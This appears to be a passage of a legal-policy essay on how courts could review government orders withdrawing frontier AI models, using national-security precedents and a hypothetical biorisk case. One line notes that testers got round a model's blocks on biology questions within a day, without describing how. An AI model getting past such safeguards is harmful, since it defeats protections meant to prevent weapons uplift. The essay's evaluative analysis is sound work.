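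A second opinion can make up for a mediocre test. If a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of safe ones, a warning is three times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. If a separate team with the same error rates also gives a warning, the two warnings together are nine times as likely for a dangerous model, and the probability that the model is dangerous rises to about 8 percent again. This works only if the teams make their mistakes independently. If the American and British testers both used the same benchmark, or the same information from the developer, the second warning adds much less evidence.

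### Whether judges would do better

Supporters of strong deference rightly point out that judges have no record of forecasting AI catastrophes either. In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is worse than about 97% of participants. No study shows that judges predict technology better than the public, although judges are not typical members of the public and hear arguments from both sides before deciding. A judge who replaced the ministry's estimate of one in fifty with her own would probably make the forecast worse.

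So the weakness of official forecasts supports a modest form of review, in which the judge checks only what she can assess without making a forecast herself. It is a poor argument for reviewing the probability afresh. She can find out whether anybody tested this model, how many warnings the agency has issued before, and whether the agency asked more than one kind of forecaster. A court can verify all of these facts, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asks for "verifiable evidence" in place of "institutional faith".

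If nobody forecasts extreme AI risk well, the official may as well decide, since somebody has to, but that doesn't justify a court in treating the official's estimate as more reliable than it is. In American courts, a developer challenging a restriction usually carries the burden of persuasion, so when the evidence is evenly balanced the restriction survives without any deference to the forecast. Deference changes the result only when the evidence before the court favours the developer, and in those cases the judge most needs to know how accurate the official's past predictions have been.

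## Whether a court can detect a pretext when evidence is secret

Officials who forecast badly may still be honest, but others give a court a pretext (a reason that is not their real one) or leave out evidence that contradicts their claims. A judge can sometimes detect this deception by comparing the official claim with the government's own files. That is much harder when some of the files are closed evidence, which the judge may read but the challenger may not.

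### Korematsu and Reynolds

In 1942 the U.S. Army removed more than 100,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu stayed in California, and a federal court convicted him of being in a forbidden area, although nobody disputed his loyalty. The government argued that it had to remove everyone because it could not separate the loyal from the disloyal in time. In 1944 the Supreme Court accepted this argument and upheld the conviction by six votes to three.

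In the early 1980s researchers found government papers that the justices had never seen. According to the ABA Journal's *Acting SG Katyal Tells of Mistakes by a Predecessor*, Charles Fahy, the Solicitor General who argued the government's case, had not told the Court about an intelligence report that found only a small percentage of Japanese Americans to be a possible threat. The FBI had investigated stories of people signalling to Japanese submarines and found nothing to support them, but its reports never reached the Court either, according to the educational site DocsTeach. General John DeWitt, who gave the removal orders, had first written that no amount of time would have been enough to tell who was loyal. That contradicted the government's argument about lack of time, so the War Department had him revise his report and burned copies of the original.

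Judge Patel set aside Korematsu's conviction in 1984 (*Korematsu v. U.S.*). In 1986, Judge Voorhees set aside one of Gordon Hirabayashi's two wartime convictions (*Hirabayashi v. United States*), and an appeals court set aside the other a year later. Neal Katyal acknowledged Fahy's mistakes for the Justice Department in 2011 (*Confession of Error*). But Immigration History notes that Patel's ruling left the principle of "military necessity" in place, because she found only that prosecutors had misled the Supreme Court about the facts. The Supreme Court disowned its 1944 decision in 2018, in the same opinion that upheld the travel ban without asking for the secret report behind it.

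The second case began in October 1948, when a B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment, and nine people died. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security and would not let the trial judge read it, so he ruled for the widows. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court overturned his ruling by six votes to three without reading the report. The justices held that a judge should accept a claim of secrecy, sometimes without inspecting the document, if the circumstances show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. This rule, known as the state secrets privilege, can keep evidence out of a lawsuit altogether.

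The Air Force declassified the accident report in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. It described an engine fire and missing heat shields, and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. The families asked the courts to reopen the case for fraud. The Third Circuit refused in 2005, because it could read the Air Force's sworn statements as claiming only that details of the aircraft and its mission were sensitive. The claim looks badly overstated, but no court has found that it was a lie.

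Neither case shows how often officials mislead judges. People examined these files because they had reason to be suspicious, and most secret files never get that scrutiny. Suppose officials made 1,000 secret claims in court, historians later checked the 20 most suspicious, and ten of those were false. Half of the checked claims were false, but the share among all 1,000 could be anything from 1 percent, if every unchecked claim was true, to 99 percent, if every unchecked claim was false. Korematsu and Reynolds are better evidence about courts than about officials, because ordinary litigation missed the problem both times. The truth came out of archives about 40 years later in Korematsu and about 50 years later in Reynolds.

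### Comparing the stated reason with the file

Courts sometimes catch a false reason much sooner. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, decided that the next census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a five-to-four majority, rejected that explanation. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since his first weeks in office, that his staff had asked other officials for a reason to include it, and that the Justice Department requested it only after Commerce asked it to. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* quotes the Court's finding of a "significant mismatch" between the decision and the reason given for it.

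Roberts thought the evidence could reasonably support adding the question, and he accepted that officials often have political motives besides the reasons they state. Ross's decision failed because the only reason he gave was not genuine. Judges can compare a stated reason with the record in this way without any expertise. The Northern District of California did so when it found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic, although the D.C. Circuit found no retaliation in the company's exclusion under a different statute.

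This method depends on the court getting the right documents. The government's first file on the census contained little of this history, and a trial judge had to order officials to hand over more. American courts normally question officials' motives only when there is strong evidence of bad faith, and a challenger can rarely find that evidence in a file that officials selected. If a security agency had classified the emails, the challengers might never have learned that the request was Commerce's own idea.

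### Listings that failed on their evidence

A judge can often avoid deciding whether officials are sincere by asking whether the evidence supports their stated reason at all. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the smartphone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. It gave no explanation until Xiaomi sued, then produced a two-page memo that relied on two facts: Xiaomi was investing in 5G and AI, and a Chinese ministry had honoured its chief executive as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

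In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that security decisions deserve heightened deference, but he still suspended the Pentagon's listing of Xiaomi as a Communist Chinese military company. The Pentagon's memo misquoted the statute and never explained how the two facts it relied on, an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI, met the statute's requirements. More than 500 entrepreneurs had won the same award, including the makers of infant formula and a chili sauce, and every phone company was adding 5G and AI. Contreras reasoned that if such investments were enough, the Pentagon could list any Chinese firm whose technology had a military use, and perhaps American firms with Chinese subsidiaries. Two months later, the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from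 the list, according to the law firm Wiley's *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021).

The Pentagon listed WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers, under a newer statute. It published a one-sentence justification, and the company first saw the internal report behind it during the lawsuit. According to the report, a Chinese state-owned aviation group held 5.32 percent of WuXi. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), an August ruling from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge James Boasberg noticed that the report's sources instead showed that a fund linked to the group had put 5.32 percent of its own money into WuXi shares. The company calculated that the fund's holding was worth about $200,000, or 0.001 percent of WuXi.

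The report also claimed that WuXi had run drug studies in partnership with universities and a hospital tied to the Chinese military, but the cited table listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The same table showed the University of Michigan in a more central role in one study. Boasberg wrote that, by the Pentagon's logic, Michigan would be a Chinese military company too. He suspended the listing even though he described review in this field as "extremely deferential."

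Neither judge accused anyone of lying, and carelessness would explain both files. This helps a court, which can reject a claim that the officials' own sources contradict without deciding what they really thought. A judge reviewing an AI restriction could check claims the same way. If officials write in a memo that a model "succeeded in 40 percent of attacks", she can look in the testers' report to see whether that figure refers to complete attacks or only to the first step of each.

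But a court will not detect a well-prepared pretext by reading the sources. If officials want to punish a developer and can find a genuine test that makes its model look dangerous, the file will support the restriction. In the census case, likewise, the evidence was adequate, and only the history of the decision revealed the pretext.

### What Hesai won

A company that sees the evidence before the decision can correct mistakes like these itself. Judge Garcia (2026) held for the D.C. Circuit in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the Constitution requires the Pentagon to show a company the evidence before putting it on the list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, in January 2024. In October, after Hesai had sued, the Pentagon withdrew that listing and immediately replaced it with another on partly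 new grounds. Hesai saw the new evidence only afterwards.

Under the ruling, officials must tell a company that they intend to list it, show it the unclassified material they plan to rely on, and let it respond before they decide. Companies have this right because the list both damages their reputation and automatically bars them from some government contracts. The drone maker DJI had lost a similar claim four days earlier. It argued only that the stigma had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to show because it was the market leader.

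Officials can delay the notice if they show a specific need. The Pentagon argued that companies might use a warning to hide their ties to China, but Garcia saw no particular reason to fear this from Hesai, a publicly traded firm that already knew the Pentagon was interested in it. He also refused to treat the error as harmless. Hesai did not have to prove that its answer would have changed the decision, because nobody could know that.

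The court left Hesai's October 2024 listing in force while the Pentagon corrects its procedure. It did not decide whether the evidence was good enough, an issue Hesai had lost in the lower court. The Pentagon had also listed the company again in June 2026. An AI developer that won in the same way would learn more about the case against it, but its model might stay off the market.

Early notice can also produce evidence about sincerity. If a developer shows officials that the main fact they rely on is wrong, and they announce the restriction anyway without answering, they seem less likely to have believed their stated reason. WuXi sent the Pentagon a letter disputing all three findings, and the department published its justification unchanged hours later. That may not show insincerity, because the list may already have been final when the letter arrived.

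### Three questions about a security claim

Just Security proposes a way to decide when a judge should look for a pretext and when she should simply defer:

1. Is the action an operational judgment, such as which software the military will use, or a legal sanction?
2. Does the stated danger fit the consequence that officials imposed?
3. Does the record support the stated reason or contradict it?

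Courts would defer substantially to operational judgments. If officials impose a sanction, they would get no extra deference for invoking security, and judges would compare their stated reason with the record, as Chief Justice Roberts did in the census case. The Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude would count as an operational judgment, while pressure on other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic would count as a sanction.

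The second and third questions are useful in almost any case, but the first is hard to apply to AI restrictions, because an order that withdraws a model from the public is neither a decision about the government's own tools nor necessarily a punishment. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic could have been an honest attempt to protect the public or a punishment, and its effect on the company would have been the same. Treating every such order as a sanction would at least make officials explain it. The proposal's own examples also don't fit the distinction neatly. In one, Judge Amir Ali restored the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, after finding that the government had revoked it in retaliation. Yet the article lists decisions about access to classified information among those judges should leave alone.

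Justice Clarence Thomas raised the main objection in his census case dissent. He warned that because political opponents can always accuse officials of bad faith, courts might end up investigating motives in every controversial decision. According to the article, its questions keep judges within the record and away from intelligence assessments. That answers the worry about judges' competence but not about the number of claims, because a president who insults companies in public supplies material for many lawsuits. Courts could limit the number by ordering further disclosure only when there is a contradiction in the officials' own documents, and not because of an insult alone.

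An official who resents a company may still have a sound test showing that its model can break into hospitals. The retaliation standard that Lin applied allows for this, since officials win if they prove that they would have acted the same way without that resentment. If their proof is a secret test, the outcome of the case depends on how the court handles secret evidence.

### Four ways to handle secret evidence

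Courts have developed several compromises between open justice and secrecy:

| Method | Who reads the secret evidence | What the challenger can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-only inspection | The judge | The open evidence, and whatever the challenger can guess |
| Unclassified evidence or a summary | The judge | The facts that officials agree to release |
| A lawyer with a security clearance | The judge and the challenger's own lawyer | Potentially all of it, but without asking the client about the secret parts |
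| A special advocate and a gist | The judge and an independent lawyer | The main allegations, while the advocate contests the rest |

DJI's case shows why a judge should at least read the secret material. In the public version of its report, the Pentagon blacked out everything except the heading in the section explaining how DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The trial judge upheld the finding without reading the secret version, relying on government lawyers' arguments about unclassified facts. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) overturned that part of the ruling because the hidden passage might have had nothing to do with the facts the lawyers cited. He sent the case back so that the trial judge could read the classified report and decide whether DJI or its lawyers should see any of it.

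Inspection by the judge alone would probably have settled the dispute in *Reynolds*, because a judge reading the accident report could have seen that it had little to do with secret equipment. It would not have helped Korematsu, because the documents that undermined the government's case were missing from what the Court received. A judge who reads a file alone has no one to point out what is missing.

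A challenger who sees the unclassified evidence or a summary can answer at least part of the case. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up four wind-farm companies it had bought near a Navy training area in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the president acted. The court did not give Ralls access to any classified material, so this right helps a challenger very little when all the important evidence is classified.

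A summary can fill part of that gap. In 2004 the Treasury froze the assets of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, and for years told it only one of the three reasons. The Ninth Circuit held in 2011 that officials should have given the charity proper notice of the reasons and considered providing an unclassified summary or giving access to a lawyer with a security clearance. But the judges, who had read the classified file, upheld the designation because they thought the charity's answers would have made no difference. Garcia's reasoning in Hesai's case, that a court cannot assume this, seems better, because a judge who has heard only one side's account of a secret file cannot easily tell whether the other side had an answer.

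Officials also write the summaries. A developer learns almost nothing from "The model assisted a hostile actor", but it can search its logs if the summary says "In March, a user in a named country got working code for an attack on hospital software". The more a court suspects a pretext, the less it should rely on officials to decide how specific the summary is.

### Special advocates

Britain goes further. Parliament created special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights had criticised the lack of effective review when ministers deported people on security grounds. A special advocate is a security-cleared barrister who represents the challenger's interests in closed hearings. The advocate reads all the closed evidence that officials produce, argues for releasing more of it, and cross-examines the officials' witnesses. But after reading the closed evidence, the advocate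 generally needs permission to discuss the case with the challenger.

Special advocates sometimes expose errors that a judge would miss. In 2006, one who was working on two separate security cases noticed that officials had given contradictory accounts of the same false passport, which nobody could have known from only one of the files.

The ban on communication is the system's main weakness, because often only the challenger knows the innocent explanation. The House of Lords partly addressed this problem in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009) by holding that people under control orders must be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocate effective instructions, even if the details stay secret. Lawyers call this minimum the gist. If officials consider even the gist of an allegation too sensitive to disclose, they cannot make that allegation decisive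 to their case.

The Court of Appeal applied the rule to a company in 2010, when the Iranian bank Bank Mellat challenged an order excluding it from Britain's financial markets. A year later the UK Supreme Court held in *Tariq* that the rule did not apply to a discrimination claim by an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance, partly because his liberty was not at stake. It is therefore uncertain how much a British court would disclose to an AI developer.

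Bank Mellat's case also suggests that judges may overestimate how much they need secret evidence. In 2013 the Supreme Court held a closed hearing at the government's request, over the bank's objection, and found that the closed material made no difference. The bank won on the open evidence, mainly because the Treasury could not justify singling it out when other Iranian banks posed a similar risk. A developer could likewise argue, without seeing any secret evidence, that it had been singled out from other developers that posed a similar risk.

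### Dangerous test results

Secrecy in many AI cases has a different purpose than in terrorism cases, where officials may need to keep evidence from the suspect himself. If officials say that a domestic developer's model can design a pathogen, they mainly want to keep the model's answers from the public. The developer has the model and could produce those answers itself, so there is little reason to hide them from its safety staff. A court could let a few named employees read the transcripts under an order forbidding them to share the contents.

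The government has a stronger case for keeping its own knowledge secret. If a weapons scientist marks a model's advice about a nuclear device as right or wrong, the developer could learn from the marked transcript which steps work. Officials could release the questions and the model's answers but withhold the marks. The developer could then check whether the testers used the normal version of the model, and a cleared expert could check the marking for the judge. The concern about the challenger itself applies again if the developer is a foreign company with close ties to a hostile government.

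Leaving out evidence is especially easy with AI, since a model may fail at a task many times and then succeed. If a model breaks into a test network in only 3 percent of attempts, 100 independent attempts have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. Officials could show a judge a genuine transcript of one success, but she could not tell from it whether the model had succeeded in three of the 100 attempts or in 40. She would need the full log of attempts, including the failures, and a saved copy of the exact version of the model the testers used.

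A special advocate working alone would have difficulty assessing secret technical evidence. A barrister can spot conflicting accounts of the same passport but may miss a flaw in the design of a test. The advocate would need an independent technical adviser with a security clearance, who could be hard to find.

### When the claim comes from a rival

The official claim may come from a competitor of the model's developer. A competitor has the skills to test the model and may find a real danger before the government does, but it also gains customers if the model is taken off the market. Security agencies usually protect the identity of their sources, which would hide the competitor's financial interest from the developer, the company best able to point it out.

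The judge should therefore know who supplied the claim and what they sell, even if nobody else does. The gist could often include that the source makes a competing product, without naming the source, though in a market with only three or four leading developers that may be enough to identify it. If the competitor's testing methods are trade secrets, courts have experience from patent cases, where they let outside lawyers and experts see documents that a rival's own staff may not.

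A competitor's financial motive does not make its claim false, and a judge learns more from what the agency did after receiving the claim. If the agency's own testers repeated the work on the same model and got the same result, the competitor's motive hardly matters. If officials tested nothing and copied the competitor's conclusions into a memo within a few days, the judge has no official expertise to defer to and has reason to ask why they accepted the claim so quickly.

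## How a court could review an AI restriction step by step

In a new hypothetical case, an agency orders a developer to withdraw an AI model for 90 days. It forecasts a 1 percent chance that, if the model stays available during that time, someone will use it in an attack that kills more than 10,000 people. The only evidence is one classified test, which outside experts dispute.

In the test, people with no training in biology planned how to produce a dangerous pathogen. Graders judged that those who used the model wrote workable plans far more often than those who had only the internet. The developer saw an unclassified summary and replied before the order took effect. Outside biologists who read the summary objected that a beginner with a good plan may still fail in a laboratory. The agency mentions this objection in its memo but doesn't answer it. It does explain that blocking questions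 about biology would not be enough, because the testers got round such blocks within a day.

Assume that the withdrawal costs the developer and its customers $500 million, and that Congress has passed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The judge can then examine the five parts of the official claim one at a time.

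### The meaning of the statute

The judge must decide whether a 1 percent chance of an attack that would kill ten thousand people is an "imminent catastrophic risk". Ten thousand deaths are far above the bill's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to exist now, but the attack does not have to be close. The risk can therefore meet this definition even though the attack will probably never happen and "imminent" normally describes something about to happen. The judge must also decide whether 1 percent is "material", for which the bill gives no number.

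A judge can't answer these questions with evidence about the model. A strongly deferential judge accepts any rational reading of the words. Under the other three views, judges interpret the words themselves, though one who considers the stakes might call 1 percent material when the harm is 10,000 deaths but immaterial when it is 51 injuries. The agency probably wins under all four views.

The definition covers help with a biological weapon only if that help is not publicly available, so the agency's test needed to compare the model's answers with what is available on the internet. Alarming answers from the model alone would not have been enough.

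### The test

When reviewing the facts, the judge asks whether the test happened as officials describe it and what it showed about this model. Good evidence would include a log of every attempt, a saved copy of the version tested, the graders' instructions and a reply to critics.

A judge applying strong deference would uphold the order on a senior official's sworn statement alone. Under reasoned-decision review, she reads the classified report in private and checks whether it answers the biologists' objection. It doesn't, and the objection is serious because in Active Site's trial, novices with AI did no better at real laboratory work than novices with only the internet. She can send the order back without deciding whether the biologists are right.

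A judge who exercises independent judgment only on questions of law and rights would accept the agency's account unless a right depended on it. The developer had notice and a chance to reply, but if the judge treated the model's output as speech, she would have to examine the test closely enough to decide whether the order restricts more than necessary. On the stakes-based view, weaker evidence is enough when more lives are at risk, but officials still have to show how the harm could happen. The test probably does that, even if it is flawed.

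### The forecast

Officials also have to explain how they got from a test result to 1 percent. They could estimate how many groups want such a weapon, how many would try within 90 days and how often they would succeed with the model's help, giving reasons and a range for each figure. A judge applying strong deference doesn't check the memo's estimates. Under reasoned-decision review, she checks that each step has a reason and, if it does, accepts the result even if she would have chosen other numbers. The independent-judgment view would change this review only if a right is at stake.

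On the stakes-based view, the attack would cost at least $100 billion at $10 million per life, so a $500 million restriction that removes the whole danger is worthwhile if the chance of attack is above 0.5 percent. Officials forecast a 1 percent chance, but they calculated it as if the test had proved that the model helps beginners build a weapon. If the probability that the model does so is t, and it poses no danger otherwise, the forecast becomes t × 1 percent. The order is then justified only if t is more than one half.

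The judge has no good way to put an exact number on t, but she can ask the agency whether it is more than 50 percent sure that success on paper carries over to a laboratory, and why. So although the stakes-based view takes small chances of disaster seriously, it could be harder on this order than strong deference would be. The 50 percent threshold depends on the death toll, though. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, t has to exceed only 5 percent, so the judge should check the casualty estimate as carefully as the test.

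### The choice of how much risk to accept

At this step, the judge asks who decided that 1 percent was too high and whether Congress authorized that person to decide. A signed statement and a record of how the agency treated similar models should be enough evidence. All four views leave the choice mainly to officials. Under reasoned-decision review, the agency would have trouble defending the restriction if it had let a rival's model stay on the market despite the same test results and hadn't explained why.

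Under another part of the bill, outside organisations would assess the largest developers on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The section on emergency orders has no such benchmark, so a court could reasonably infer that Congress wanted the Secretary to make this choice without a formula.

### The fit between risk and measure

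Finally, the judge asks whether something less than full withdrawal would have worked. Under the bill, officials can limit an order to certain users or uses. The order must also describe any correction the developer could make to end the danger, but officials may issue it even if such a correction exists.

The reason the memo gives for rejecting blocks on biology questions satisfies reasoned-decision review, although the judge might also ask about limiting the model to vetted customers. Under strong deference, the agency doesn't have to compare the order with narrower limits. If a free-speech claim triggers intermediate scrutiny, the agency needs evidence that narrower limits would fail. On the stakes-based view, the judge asks how much danger the order removes. If half of the possible attackers could switch to a rival's model, the threshold doubles to 1 percent, which the forecast only just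 reaches even if the test is certainly right.

| Part of the claim | Strong deference | Reasoned-decision review | Independent judgment on law and rights | Stakes-based standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the statute | Any rational reading is enough | Judge decides; agency probably wins | Judge decides; agency probably wins | Judge decides; agency probably wins |
| The test | A sworn statement is enough | Fails, because the objection has no answer | Accepted unless a right is at stake | Passes, because it shows a possible way to cause harm |
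| The forecast | Accepted | Passes, because each step has a reason | Accepted unless a right is at stake | Passes only if the test is more than 50% likely to be right |
| Acceptable risk | Left to officials | Left to officials if they treat similar models alike | Left to officials if Congress gave them the choice | Left to officials if their choices are consistent |
| The fit | Accepted | Passes, because officials considered the obvious alternative | Accepted unless a right is at stake | Depends on whether attackers could use other models |
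| **The order** | **Stands** | **Goes back to the agency** | **Stands** | **Uncertain** |

An American judge would normally combine the two middle approaches by deciding the law herself and reviewing the agency's reasoning on the facts. She would then send the order back to the agency.

### Changing one fact at a time

| Change | Strong deference | Reasoned-decision review | Independent judgment on law and rights | Stakes-based standard |
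|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order is permanent | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| The developer had criticised the agency | Stands | Goes back to the agency | Agency may have to prove it would have acted anyway | Uncertain, with less trust in the agency |
| A second laboratory gets the same result by a better method | Stands | Stands, after a new decision | Stands | Probably stands |

A court would strike down a permanent order under any approach to deference, because the bill makes final orders lapse after 90 days and even a very deferential judge would enforce a limit that clear. If Congress had allowed permanent orders, the stakes-based calculation would change less than one might expect, because the harm done by withdrawing a model and the danger prevented by withdrawing it both grow with time. The calculation does change when rivals release equally capable models, because the order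 then prevents less of the danger.

If the developer had publicly criticised the agency, the model would be just as dangerous. A strongly deferential judge would probably still uphold the order, as the Supreme Court upheld the travel ban despite the president's statements about Muslims. Under reasoned-decision review, criticism alone is rarely enough to justify an inquiry into motives. The criticism would matter most on the independent-judgment view. Under the retaliation test that Judge Lin applied, the agency may have to prove that it would have issued the order without the criticism. Its evidence is the disputed model test, so officials would have to persuade the judge that they sincerely relied on it. How they treated a rival that had a similar model but had not criticised them would be better evidence than anything in the test report.

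A second test helps little if it would probably give the same result whether or not the danger is real. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the first result reflects a real danger. Another laboratory then has beginners do harmless laboratory work that requires the same skills. This test has a 90 percent chance of showing that the model helps them if the danger is real, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If it shows that the model helps, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 75 percent, and the forecast becomes 0.75 percent, which is above the threshold. But if the laboratory only grades more plans on paper, the chance of a positive result might be 80 percent even if the danger isn't real. A positive result would then raise her estimate only to about 43 percent, and the order would still fail.

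Under reasoned-decision review, the agency also has to issue a new decision that relies on the second test, because its lawyers can't add new reasons in court.

### Court-appointed experts

A federal judge can appoint her own expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and both sides can question that expert. According to *Court-Appointed Expert Panels* (Reisinger, 1998), judges do this because the parties' own experts may be biased or rely on questionable science, and because the judges themselves may not understand the scientific issues well enough to rule on the evidence.

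*Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) examines two panels of scientists that courts appointed in lawsuits over silicone breast implants. One advised a judge in Oregon. The other, made up of four scientists, served thousands of cases from across the country. After about two years, it found no good evidence that the implants caused diseases of the immune system.

Courts rarely appoint their own experts. Joe Cecil, who co-wrote the study, said that when he began his research in 1990, he found far more articles recommending such appointments than actual appointments, according to CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*.

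Two years is far too long for a 90-day order, but one expert with a security clearance could probably answer a narrow question in a few weeks, such as whether success on paper predicts success in a laboratory. The main weakness is that a judge might also ask whether the 1 percent forecast is right, which would in effect let the expert decide the case. The expert has no better record of predicting catastrophes than the agency, so the court should limit the appointment to the test.

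### Specialist tribunals

A legislature could instead create a tribunal whose members already understand the subject. In Sweden's land and environment courts, for example, technically trained judges sit alongside lawyers. But expertise won't make a tribunal more independent if a higher court tells it to defer. Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission usually includes someone with experience of security work, and in *Rehman* the House of Lords still told it to respect the Home Secretary's view of the danger.

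A tribunal for frontier AI would need permanent staff but might hear only a few cases a year. A tribunal that sees the same parties repeatedly may also become too close to them. In 1910 the United States created a Commerce Court to review orders against railways. Critics thought it favoured the railways, and the Senate removed one of its judges for improper dealings with them. Congress abolished the court in 1913. An AI tribunal would hear from a handful of developers and one or two agencies, and would probably recruit its technical members from those same organisations.

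### Outside replication

In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency set limits on fine particles in the air, relying heavily on two studies whose data outsiders had not seen. The Health Effects Institute, which the agency and the car industry funded, then reanalysed the data. The main results held up, and auditors found only a few errors in the older study, such as a wrong date of death for two of the 250 people they checked.

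But *The EPA's Secret Science*, a Fox News piece hostile to the agency, pointed out that the institute reported three years after the rules became final. Reanalysis is also inherently limited, because it can miss flaws in the original data collection.

Replication should work better for AI models. A laboratory with a saved copy of the model can run a new test. Active Site's trial took eight weeks, so a repeat could be finished before a 90-day order expires. The agency would have to share its methods with people who have security clearances, and each additional laboratory makes a leak more likely. Still, an agency that did nothing during the 90 days to check its test would have a poor case for renewing the order.

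### Less deference as time passes

Judges can also follow Justice Holmes's approach to emergency rent control, accepting thin evidence at first and demanding more later. The Supreme Court's pandemic cases roughly fit this pattern. In May 2020 the Court refused, 5–4, to suspend California's limits on church attendance. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that officials need broad latitude when medical facts are uncertain. In February 2021 the Court blocked California's total ban on indoor worship in the worst-affected areas. Roberts voted to block the ban, writing that deference, "though broad, has its limits."

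Time had passed, but Justice Barrett had also replaced Justice Ginsburg, and the later rule was a ban, which is stricter than a limit on numbers. The stricter rule might explain Roberts's vote, but the change in the Court's membership can't.

This approach requires officials to collect better evidence while they are still dealing with the danger. Its weakness is that nobody knows whether the court's patience will last two months or ten. In the invented case, a judge could avoid this uncertainty by telling the agency at the start what she expects to see by day 60.

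### Expiry dates

An expiry date in the statute also removes that uncertainty. American drug officials can temporarily ban a new substance without first completing the usual scientific review if the ban is needed to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The ban lasts two years and can be extended for one more. Officials can therefore act quickly, but they have to collect evidence to make the ban permanent.

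The time limit burdens officials, who have to justify the ban again, and businesses, which can't plan around a measure that may or may not end. The main weakness is that extensions become routine. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a whole class of substances related to fentanyl. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2025. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by requiring a new finding for each renewal, "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". A judge would have to make sure that the agency had reassessed the facts and not just reissued its earlier finding.

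Short orders are also hard to review before they expire. Anthropic waited more than six months for the D.C. Circuit's judgment on its exclusion from Pentagon systems, long enough for two 90-day orders to expire. A court may still rule on an expired order if the restriction is likely to return.

### Returning a decision while it stays in force

If the judge finds that the agency failed to answer the biologists, she can send the order back without cancelling it, which keeps the model off the market. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a dispute over licence fees, the D.C. Circuit considered how serious the Commission's error was and how much disruption cancellation would cause. It left the fees in force because the Commission might be able to justify them and would have had trouble collecting them again after a refund.

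Keeping the order in force while the agency explains itself suits the invented case fairly well. The agency may have a good answer about laboratory work, and nobody can undo an attack that happens while officials write that answer. But the developer loses about $5.6 million a day under an order that the court has found defective.

Officials have little reason to fix a flawed order quickly if the court leaves it in force. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit found serious flaws in a federal rule on air pollution that crosses state lines, but left it in force until the agency replaced it. The replacement took effect in 2015. In the invented case, sending the order back without a deadline would let it run its full 90 days, so the developer would gain nothing by winning in court. The judge should set a deadline, perhaps 14 days, after which the order lapses unless the agency has answered the objection.

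### Deference to audit

Most of these tools require the judge to look at the test herself or find someone who can. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests another approach for agencies that use AI in their own decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for disability benefits. Courts can't easily tell whether such a system reasons well, so under "deference to audit" they would ask whether the agency had tested it thoroughly.

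The agency would keep a file on each system, covering its purpose, data, error rates, known weaknesses, later changes and the officials responsible for it. An independent auditor would check whether the agency had met set standards. If it had, the court would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed, but not by arguing that AI is generally unreliable. An agency without an audit would face more sceptical review.

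Caputo did not write this for agencies that restrict other people's models, but by analogy, an auditor could examine the agency's test instead of an AI system. The file would record how many models the agency had tested and how many it had flagged, how graders scored the answers, how often attempts failed, and what happened when another laboratory repeated the work. In the invented case there is no audit, so the agency gets no presumption. Even with a good audit, the biologists' objection would probably still count because it identifies a specific flaw, whereas a vague complaint that the test was "unscientific" would not.

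The analogy is limited because an auditor can check 1,000 benefit decisions and count the errors, but nobody can do that with forecasts of catastrophe. An audit could therefore justify some deference to claims about what the model did in the test, but very little to the 1 percent estimate. Audits are also more useful when one system makes thousands of decisions than when an agency runs three tests a year.

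Choosing the auditor is difficult too. Caputo mentions the federal centre that tests frontier models, the Government Accountability Office and agencies' inspectors general. The centre may have run the disputed test, and it can't audit itself. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, which makes it harder to create an independent auditor inside the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so it seems the best choice, but it would need more technical staff.

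### Proposals for a statutory review process

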